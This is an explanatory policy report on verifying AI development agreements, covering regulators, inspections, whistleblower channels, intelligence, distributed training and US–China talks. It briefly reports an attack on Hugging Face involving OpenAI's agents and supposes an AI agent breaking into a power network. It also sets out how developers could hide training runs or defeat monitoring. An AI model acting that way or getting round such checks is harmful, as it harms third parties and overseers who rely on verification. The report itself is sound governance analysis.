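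*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessment, but says explicitly that no developer has to use one of the organisations that carry it out. A developer's main incentive to use one is that, if somebody sued over harm from its AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard would be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in court.

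### The federal government

Federal legislation was still stalled in September, according to MLex (2026), although California's governor and the largest AI companies were asking Congress for national rules. Illinois law lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's requirements, but only if state officials find that standard at least substantially equivalent, including its audits. New York's similar provision covers only incident reporting. Congress could still override both laws.

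The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It has no legal force, so an auditor hired under it can't compel the company to hand over anything, and a company that withdrew would pay no fine. A company that falsely told customers it was complying might face legal trouble under ordinary rules against deception.

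The federal government has used other laws more effectively. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and the Chip Security Act would add location checks on exported chips. The government can stop a model it already knows about, but no general law requires developers to tell it about new ones.

### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to demand a model. It tests by agreement with developers, so a developer with something to hide can refuse. Even so, in the spring of 2026 it was the only public body to have tested Claude Mythos directly, while the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun. AISI's technical skill probably helped, and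 a company may also be more willing to give access to an institute that can't fine it.

China's rules are compulsory but focus on services offered to the public. Under its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can require a provider to explain its training data and how its algorithms work, and to give technical help with an inspection. The measures don't apply to models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. Chinese officials may well learn about such models informally, since the government has many other ways to pressure a company, but a foreign verifier couldn't rely on that.

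China also has a counterpart to the Western testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing universities and research institutes. It has no regulatory powers.

### Staff and money

Legal powers to question AI companies are of limited use without people who can interpret the answers. In the EU's AI Office, 40 of 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If all 40 had spent six eight-hour days reading the messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged before and during the Hugging Face attack, they would have had about a minute and a half for each, compared with seven seconds for the three outside investigators. But that would have left no safety staff to work on any other company.

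Published budgets are hard to compare because the bodies do different jobs. Britain gave the task force that became AISI £100 million at its start in 2023, which paid for researchers and computing power. California officials estimated that a registry of auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to *AB 1405* (2025), the California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill. That money would pay for supervising auditors, not testing models.

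Illinois and New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering their AI laws. This protects the offices that administer them from some budget cuts and would let them hire specialists without more taxpayer money. But neither law sets a minimum number of staff, and both states will compete with AI companies for the same specialists.

### Could they find a hidden training run?

Suppose a large developer trains a model on 30,000 chips for a little over three months, using slightly more than 10^26 operations, and keeps it for internal use. The table shows when each body should learn about the model.

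| Body | If the developer reports as required | If the developer hides the run |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Within about 24 days of the start, if the AI Act applies | After a tip, or if an answer to a request looks wrong |
| Illinois | In a regular summary, once the developer has assessed the risks of internal use | Possibly at an annual audit, from 2028 |
| New York and California | In a similar summary | No routine check |
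| AISI and CAISI | Only if the developer volunteers the model | No routine check |
| Chinese regulators | Before a public release in China | Unknown |

The EU figure includes about ten days for the run to pass 10^25 operations and two weeks for the developer to notify the Commission. The Commission would then have more than two months to ask questions before training ended. But a developer that never planned to sell the model in Europe could claim that it didn't have to notify the Commission, and a dishonest one wouldn't do so. The Hugging Face attack became public in July, but the Commission didn't ask OpenAI for a full count of its incidents until nearly four months after the attack, which is long enough for a hidden run to start and finish.

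In the states, the run might not be illegal, because no law requires the developer to declare it. The Illinois auditor has the best chance of finding it, because the framework must cover the risks of using models internally, which gives the auditor good reason to ask for a complete list of models and the records behind it. If the company left the run out of those records, the auditor would need an independent count of the computing work. Brundage and colleagues place such a count at a level of assurance that is not yet feasible.

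Low fines also do little to discourage concealment. By the earlier formula, if hiding the run were worth $100 million and the only loss were a $1 million fine, the chance of detection would have to exceed 99 per cent to deter the developer. With a $1.5 billion fine, the chance would have to exceed only about 6 per cent. The EU's maximum fine could therefore deter a developer even if detection were quite unlikely, if the Commission were willing to impose it on an American company. The possible investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

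State officials could improve their chances without new legislation. New York's office may consider further reporting requirements, and Illinois lets its agency decide what else a disclosure statement must contain. Either could try to require companies to list every training run above 10^26 operations, with its site and number of chips. Officials could compare the list with the energy reports that Congress's permitting bill requires from data centres. However, the penalty for false information in a disclosure statement is only $1,000 a day. Over a year that is $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

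## Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence

Inspections, insiders' reports and espionage need almost no new technology, so they could begin years before anyone builds chips or sensors good enough for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready for use now, though labour-intensive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip counts are less than a year away and jointly monitored perimeters less than two. MIRI's *Summary* of that paper says in-person inspections could start almost immediately.

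These estimates leave out the time governments need to agree to let inspectors in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not settle its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A single country can start a whistleblower programme without a treaty, and intelligence agencies can work without any agreement.

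### A visit to a declared data centre

Suppose an agreement covers a site with 100,000 chips. An inspection could go like this:

1. The operator sends the verifier a list of every chip by serial number, with its rack, and plans of the building.
2. Inspectors walk through the site and look for rooms, power cables or generators that are missing from the plans. The IAEA makes similar checks at nuclear plants, including during construction.
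3. They count the racks and compare a random sample of chips with the list. If the chips keep activity logs, the inspectors examine those too.
4. They examine some machines closely for signs of tampering.
5. They put numbered seals on the racks and cameras at the doors.
6. On later visits, some of them unannounced, they check the seals, read the camera and sensor records on site, and ask the operator to explain any change in the inventory.

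If each chip takes five minutes to check, three inspectors could check the sample of 300 from the earlier example in about a day. Checking all 100,000 chips would take them nearly 350 working days.

Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, that the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. They add that under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors stationed outside former missile factories could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Guards at a data centre would have a harder job because a person can carry a chip out in a bag.

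Inspectors could also stay on site permanently. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. A similar arrangement would be a small expense for a data centre that cost billions.

### What inspectors must not see

An inspector inside a data centre could learn much more than the number of chips. The operator has to protect its model weights, training data and customers' messages, and even the cabling may reveal how the operator trains its models. Some of the machines may be doing military work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that a monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

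Arms controllers deal with this problem through managed access, in which the host restricts what inspectors see but still lets them answer the question they came to answer. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times. At a data centre, the operator could also cover screens and cabling, and open only a few racks so that inspectors can check whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. The inspectors would have to pick the racks at random, because an operator could avoid picking any where the equipment had been tampered with.

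For the most sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues propose more automatic monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. If the verifier still can't get enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Few armed forces would accept this for computers they rely on.

Daley wants the host to be able to check what inspectors recorded, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work when the other side is a state.

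### A challenge inspection

Routine visits cover only declared sites. If a satellite picture or a tip points to an undeclared one, another state could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to investigate a suspicion. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons can already make such visits (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

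Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state would take its evidence to a council whose first members are the United States and China. The council could ask for more information, which might resolve an innocent case. If the council agreed by consensus to an inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, foreign officials could watch the building and search people and vehicles leaving it. Inspectors approved by both sides would then go in.

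An operator could erase its records within those 24 hours, but would struggle to get 10,000 chips (1,250 servers, at eight chips each) past officials searching every vehicle. The heavy power lines and cooling equipment would also remain.

The consensus rule is a serious weakness because the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory, and would learn of the request before the 24 hours began. Other states could treat a veto as a sign of guilt, but a veto would be a weaker basis for sanctions than the discovery of undeclared chips.

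The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. In the earlier screening example, only four or five of about 200 flagged buildings were hidden data centres. If inspectors visited 20 of the flagged buildings at random, they would have slightly more than a one-in-three chance of finding at least one hidden data centre in the first year. They would need better leads, such as a tip from someone who had worked at one.

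### The test-ban dispute of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over the number of inspections in 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

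Neither figure came from a scientific calculation. Suppose a country had 100 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 3 per cent chance of catching the test, and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. By the earlier formula for deterrence, three visits would deter a government only if it stood to lose more than 32 times what it could gain by cheating. With seven visits, the loss would have to be more than 13 times the gain.

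Seismologists could improve these odds by picking out the most suspicious tremors, but how much a secret test was worth to Moscow and how much risk Washington should accept were political judgements. Both governments also had to consider that inspectors might spy.

Opponents of the ban could always point to a possible way of cheating. For example, a large underground cavity can muffle the shock from an explosion, but how much this mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents could choose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters could stress how difficult it would be and the consequences for a state that was caught.

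The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which needed intrusive inspections, and both countries kept testing underground. An AI agreement could avoid the same dispute by covering only large, visible data centres, but developers could then move forbidden work to smaller ones.

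### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. The table shows the three it discusses in detail.

| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information on nuclear programmes | Database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
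| Voluntary reports beyond a state's legal duties | More published information on compute use and outside audits | Medium | Depends on companies' willingness |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware at a data centre | Low | No international body can demand it |

Hardware lists received a low rating because the institution they require does not exist, not because chips are hard to count. The rating is therefore compatible with the estimate that inspectors could be counting chips within a year. A public database would be cheap to run. At the IAEA, software collects new material twice a day, and each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day checking it.

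Another IAEA practice that would work for AI is to compare what a state reports with what inspectors measure and with information from other sources. Someone who falsifies one of these would have to make the others match.

The IAEA's accounting method works for chips but not for model weights. If a plant received 100 kg of uranium and shipped 60 kg, inspectors should find 40 kg there, and any missing uranium must have gone elsewhere. Chips can be counted in the same way because removing one lowers the count. But copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the inventory still balances after a theft.

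AI chips also have civilian uses, and inspectors can't tell by examining a chip whether it trained a forbidden model last month or forecast the weather. To find out, they need the logs, sensors and recomputation described earlier. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can measure uranium's isotopes to see how far a plant has enriched it, and can find traces of nuclear material after someone has removed the rest.

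*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that inspectors can count centrifuges but have no equivalent way to measure what an AI system can do. It adds that inspectors can check physical material without being as capable as the party they inspect, but must be as capable to check capabilities. An "IAEA for AI" would therefore count hardware reliably, but judge much less reliably whether a model was dangerous.

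### A protected channel for insiders

People who work on a forbidden model know things that an inspector could not learn by examining a chip. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier keep a secure office near the company, and that the company regularly send relevant staff there. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. The visits would be in person because encrypted messages don't protect someone whose screen is being filmed or whose employer has tampered with their computer.

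An employee could help the verifier without knowing that anyone had broken a rule. At the office, she would read the company's declarations about her own work on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives could see. If the declarations listed her cluster as idle in March, when she was training a model on it, she could report that they were false without handing over code or weights. The company and the verifier would agree in advance on the subjects she could discuss. This would also make disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissed researchers less likely.

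The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers across borders. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation, and it would ban retaliation against whistleblowers and their families. Governments would also offer them asylum and travel documents.

Existing laws provide some protection for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report breaches of securities law 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people exposed the misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the three received $83 million. An employee who reported an AI company would probably qualify for such a reward only if the company had also misled investors.

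California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. But neither law could do much to protect an engineer elsewhere whose government had ordered a hidden training run.

Rewards could also tempt people to make false accusations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone else can confirm the report.

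### How many people know

If n people know of a violation and each has an independent chance q of reporting it in time, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n

OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft staff, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. The table compares groups of those sizes with a group of 20.

| People who know | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | 1% chance | 5% chance |
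|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 287 | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,254 | 71% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A state planning a violation would try to reduce both numbers by choosing loyal people and telling them as little as possible. The figures for large groups are therefore too optimistic if most members don't realise that the work is forbidden.

A hidden data centre is harder to keep secret than hidden work at a known one, because builders, equipment suppliers, maintenance staff and accountants may also notice something. Defeating the chips' security features would require still more people, including hardware security specialists. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in that field, including graduate students.

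As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest training these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

### When the state silences insiders

The main objection to relying on insiders is that a government can watch them, threaten their families or imprison them. It could also send the verifier only loyal staff, or impostors. The verifier could compare the staff list with published papers and social media, and ask the people it is sent questions that only someone in that job could answer. Any impostor would also know about the deception and could report it.

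These safeguards would make suppression harder, but Baker and colleagues admit that a determined state might still find enough loyal people and keep everyone else ignorant. Asylum helps only those who can get out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recounts how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite a treaty banning them, until defectors exposed the programme. The treaty had no formal inspections, so defectors filled the gap, but a verifier can't count on someone defecting in time.

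### Interviews

Interviews can help detect violations even if nobody wants to report them. Interviewers could separately ask ten engineers what they worked on in March and how many chips they used, then compare the answers. Engineers who have agreed on a false story may not have prepared for every detail. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

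Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Ten interviewers could speak to all of them in a working year if each held two interviews a day. Under the draft treaty, the researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Oversight would protect researchers from pressure by foreign interviewers, but it would also discourage them from saying anything their government wanted to hide. The private visits that Baker and colleagues propose are better for learning what a government wants to hide.

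### Intelligence that a state can't show

Intelligence agencies can investigate without the other side's consent. They can take satellite pictures, intercept messages, break into computers, recruit staff as informants, obtain electricity records, and look for unusual chip purchases in customs and banking data. States are unlikely to let an international body spy on them in these ways. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

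An intelligence agency may be convinced of a violation but unable to prove it to others. Publishing an intercepted message reveals to the other side which line is tapped, and quoting from a private meeting may expose the informant who was there. A government that received the information from an ally may also need the ally's permission to share it. If the evidence stays secret, other countries have to trust the accuser, which may have its own reasons for making the accusation.

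Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weaker intelligence services could rely on the rivalry between the United States and China, since each has good reason to catch the other cheating. If neither accuses the other, that offers some reassurance, unless both are cheating and prefer to keep quiet. If one accuses the other, a third country still can't tell whether the evidence is sound.

Secret intelligence is easier to use if inspectors need it only to decide where to look. An intelligence agency can pass on the address of a suspicious building without revealing its source, and inspectors can then collect evidence that other governments can examine. For example, states have given the IAEA satellite pictures and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, however, the accuser would first have to convince the council. The United States and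 China would both sit on that council, so either one, if accused, would see the evidence presented against it.

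## Obstacles that remain when the mechanisms are combined

A verifier can use chip logs, power sensors and whistleblowers at the same time, so that each catches some of what the others miss. This works best if they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each miss 40 per cent of violations, the share that all three miss is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or 6.4 per cent. If a single cause blinds all three, they miss 40 per cent, which is no better than one layer alone.

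Most real combinations would fall in between. In the table, each layer still misses 40 per cent overall, but some of those failures have a shared cause.

| Violations in which a shared cause blinds all three layers | Violations that all three miss |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 40% | 40% |

A weakness that is shared by all three layers and affects one violation in ten doubles the number of violations that escape. A fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce the share that escape from 13 per cent to 11, so removing the weakness would help more.

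### How independent the layers are

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but several rely on the same equipment or people. Network taps and power sensors both need small, jointly guarded clusters where the verifier can analyse the data, so an operator who compromised those clusters could defeat both. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and the recruitment of informants all depend on the same staff, so a government that entrusts a hidden training run to 20 carefully chosen engineers weakens all three.

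The six layers therefore probably provide closer to three independent checks: one inside the chips, one attached from outside and one based on people. Even these three share a weakness when the operator is a state, because the same security service may guard the building, vet the staff and handle incoming equipment.

The layers also have to cover the same kind of violation, since a violator will choose the kind that the fewest layers can detect.

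A verifier also needs a rule for what to do when only some layers raise an alarm. Acting on any single alarm keeps the miss rate at 6.4 per cent, but it adds to the false alarms that already make large sites hard to monitor. If each layer falsely flags an honest operator 1 per cent of the time, at least one will do so about 3 per cent of the time. Requiring alarms from at least two layers cuts this to 0.03 per cent but raises the miss rate to 35 per cent.

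Baker and colleagues make the choice less stark by suggesting a series of increasingly severe responses. The verifier could ask for clarification, then investigate, demand more intrusive checks, call for a temporary pause of the cluster or impose a partial penalty. A single alarm would justify asking for clarification but not imposing a penalty.

### Training spread over many sites

An operator could divide a large training run among many small sites that compute separately and exchange updates to the weights. According to Barnett, frontier AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish more efficient ways of doing this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that if a treaty bans large runs, violators will turn to distributed training because it is easier to hide. It gives a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part. Six such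 sites would have the 30,000 chips needed to reach 10^26 operations in a little over three months.

The same report's most promising answer is to limit how fast data can move in and out of each group of chips. The chips in a group of 128 might have fast links to each other but only a slow connection to everything else. When chips serve users, they send out finished tokens. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip and four bytes per token, the whole group needs about one megabyte a second. Training across sites requires far more traffic. For a model with a trillion weights, one full update at two bytes per weight is two terabytes, which would take about 23 days to send at that speed.

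The verifier would need physical access to the site to install and check such limits, but wouldn't need to see the operator's code. If better methods cut the traffic a hundredfold, the update would take about five and a half hours, so the limits would become less effective over time.

Bandwidth limits also work only at sites the verifier knows about. For other sites, Barnett suggests capping the memory allowed in each unmonitored cluster, or asking internet providers to look for traffic typical of distributed training. He concedes that a competent operator might disguise the traffic.

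Dividing a run among more sites gives the verifier more chances to find part of it. If an operator uses 30 hidden sites and the verifier has a 10 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 96 per cent. With 300 sites and a 1 per cent chance for each, it is still 95 per cent. The operator benefits only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than the number of sites grows. That could well happen, since a site with 100 chips uses only about as much power as 125 homes.

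### Capability that training compute doesn't measure

Compute thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model, but developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason longer about each problem. For a model with a trillion weights, a million tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, or one fifty-millionth of a training run of 10^26 operations. An operator could let the model reason a thousand times longer on every question without changing its declared training compute.

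Post-training is easier to include in a threshold, and Illinois and New York already count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But a threshold counts all operations equally, and a small amount of post-training may bring out a skill that a much larger amount of pre-training did not.

Barnett argues that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, operators will need large clusters that inspectors already monitor. This makes sense for automated AI research, where running ten thousand copies of a model on ten chips each would fill a site of 100,000 chips. The argument is weaker for a single task, such as finding one serious software flaw, which might need only a rack.

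A treaty could also regulate models regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The verifier would rerun computations to check that chips ran only approved models, or look for forbidden kinds of work. Barnett warns that once even a few copies of a model would be dangerous, these checks would have to cover every small cluster able to run it. If the model could do AI research, its users could also use it to find more efficient training methods without a large training run, which would further weaken the compute threshold.

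### Deletion that nobody can prove

Inspectors who watched a developer delete a banned model would still not know whether a copy remained elsewhere. Barnett points out that ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves checkpoints throughout the run. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded all these copies and checkpoints, someone might recover the weights from physical traces that the chips give off. This would be easier for the developer than for a thief, because the developer has the machines.

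Even an honest government that has deleted every copy can't prove it, so a suspicious rival may decide to keep its own copies.

Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that it would be far cheaper never to train such a model. For models that states do train, Baker and colleagues describe a possible precaution, which is to encrypt every copy so that only chips with the required security features could decrypt it. Destroying the keys would make all the copies useless, unless somebody had already extracted the keys or the weights. The system would have to be in place before training began. For existing models, the verifier can only monitor chips for signs of use, which could rule out a large deployment but not a single copy running on one rack.

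### Closed military sites

Armed forces may keep AI chips in buildings that no foreign inspector will enter. Barnett adds that a state might also have to show that it has no secret AI research programme, which is difficult even if it has none.

Barnett takes some hope from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. In 1963, the two governments had failed to agree even on the number of test-ban inspections, so such positions can change. He doubts that today's leaders would accept similar checks for AI, but thinks they might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

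A treaty could leave military sites closed to inspectors but limit the number of chips that enter them. A site with 1,000 chips would take eight years to reach 10^26 operations, so inspectors could just count chips at the gate, which would reveal little about the work inside. The limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, and it would have to cover all of a country's closed sites together. Otherwise, the armed forces could build many small ones. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would reduce the number of buildings in dispute.

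### More layers, more leaks

Every layer that helps catch violations also creates another way for secrets to leak. If six independent layers each had a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a serious leak, the chance of at least one such leak would be about 11 per cent a year. A government with valuable secrets might therefore accept two good layers but refuse six.

Some disclosures are less dangerous than they seem. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Model weights and algorithms are more sensitive because a rival could use them directly. An automatic test that reports only "pass" or "fail" protects them better than a human examiner who can ask follow-up questions, but it may overlook a violation that its designers didn't foresee.

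Combining the layers also concentrates power. Whoever holds all the results knows where each country's chips are, what they compute and which employees have complained. Governments could reduce the danger by dividing the records among several bodies, but they would then take longer to notice that an electricity reading and a whistleblower's report concerned the same site.

### What governments could still undo

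Barnett examines 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI later, and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new AI methods and longer reasoning; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can run without human help |
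| Difficult to reverse | Loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of chip production; efficient distributed training; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subversion of monitoring equipment; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Most of the reversible developments are political, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors, whereas knowledge of an algorithm can't be taken back once researchers have it. Barnett also notes that a reversible development can cause an irreversible one. If states refuse verification for a few years, one of them may train a dangerous model in the meantime. The ratings are his own judgements, and he admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance.

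Harack and colleagues sound more hopeful, although their technical assumptions are at least as pessimistic. They assume that distributed training will work with almost no loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that treaties may have to cover secret military uses. They still conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues also sketch a plausible way around every obstacle they identify, though many of their solutions still need research.

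The main disagreement is over what verification must achieve. Barnett wants to keep open the option of preventing anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, perhaps for many years. Baker and colleagues doubt that rules on compute could do this indefinitely and want to give governments time to prepare defences. A system that let a dangerous capability spread after three years would not meet Barnett's goal, but it could meet Baker and colleagues' goal if the defences were ready by then.

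The other disagreement is over how much time remains. A five-year programme could finish well before a model that Barnett would consider catastrophically dangerous if that model is ten years away, but it would come too late to prevent one that is two years away. Barnett believes such models could come soon. Harack and colleagues' estimate of how long verification would take to build doesn't settle whether it would be ready in time.

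### Time, money and trials

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that most verification methods still need years of research. Its most optimistic estimate for new hardware is that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG, a sealed device that checks a chip's work, in less than two years. They could then fit it to existing chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's estimates for mechanisms built into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "impossible". Two years for a prototype is compatible with the five years Harack and colleagues expect, since states would also need time to test and install the equipment.

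Published cost estimates are scarce, but research would probably be much cheaper than replacing chips. A team of 200 engineers at $400,000 a year each would cost $400 million over five years. That is about 0.3 per cent of the $120 billion that Baker and colleagues calculate for replacing 4 million insecure chips.

Testing might take longer than engineers expect. Baker and colleagues call for red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and suggest using companies, intelligence agencies or a public contest. If 30 independent teams failed to break a device, the chance that another equally skilled team would succeed could still be nearly 10 per cent, and a state's own specialists might be much more skilled than any of those teams.

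Some willing companies have taken part in trials. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran confidential safety tests on protected hardware. In late 2026, Nvidia was extending its location software to more customers, and evaluators were working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

According to CNA, the companies that signed the White House Accord also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, and have committed to minimum standards for internal controls by the same date. All these efforts could provide useful experience of audits and monitoring, but none tests equipment against a state determined to defeat it.

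*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also argues that physical access can often replace missing technology. Governments could therefore start before that technology was ready, but they would give up much more secrecy, or much more computing power if operators had to switch chips off.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their previous official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the first talks in mid-September,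 according to *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026).

After the two presidents met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the two governments would tell each other.

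Even a well-defined channel for incident alerts would not let one government confirm what the other reported. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power network, Washington could call it an accident, but Beijing would have only its word. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this difficulty, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Verification could therefore be used early on to check incident alerts, for example through records of an agent's actions that both governments could inspect.

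On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military operations, but VOA reports that no written statement included this. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's official account named no specific limits on military systems.

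On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He didn't say what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

The table compares these subjects with the nearest types of agreement that Harack and colleagues assessed in 2025. The match is approximate, especially for the guardrails.

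| Subject | Nearest type of agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing practice | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Incident alerts | Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |
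| Joint guardrails, if they limit data centres | Regulating data-centre computing | No | Yes |

The military understanding is the most specific commitment of the four, but it is the type that would be hardest to verify. An inspector can count a data centre's chips but can't easily establish whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

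By early December, neither government had published verification terms for any of these subjects. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month, but the summit had not yet produced an AI agreement.

Both countries would also need officials who can turn a general promise into technical rules. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". The United States has a testing centre, CAISI, while China's nearest counterpart has no regulatory powers.

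### Why the governments resist limits

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI because it could destroy the technology's potential (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent also gives a security reason, calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he says people are using in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The joint guardrails that Trump announced a day after his speech may mark a change of policy, or he may mean something much weaker than regulation.

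China, by contrast, says publicly that it favours international cooperation on AI. In July Xi warned that unequal access to the technology could create "new historical injustices", and he promoted open-source AI as a remedy. Releasing models openly would make some limits harder to verify, because a developer can't recall published weights.

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had sought AI talks because it feared losing the race, and that further American restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. These commentators don't formally speak for the government, but their argument helps explain why China might see a chip registry as a way to enforce American export controls.

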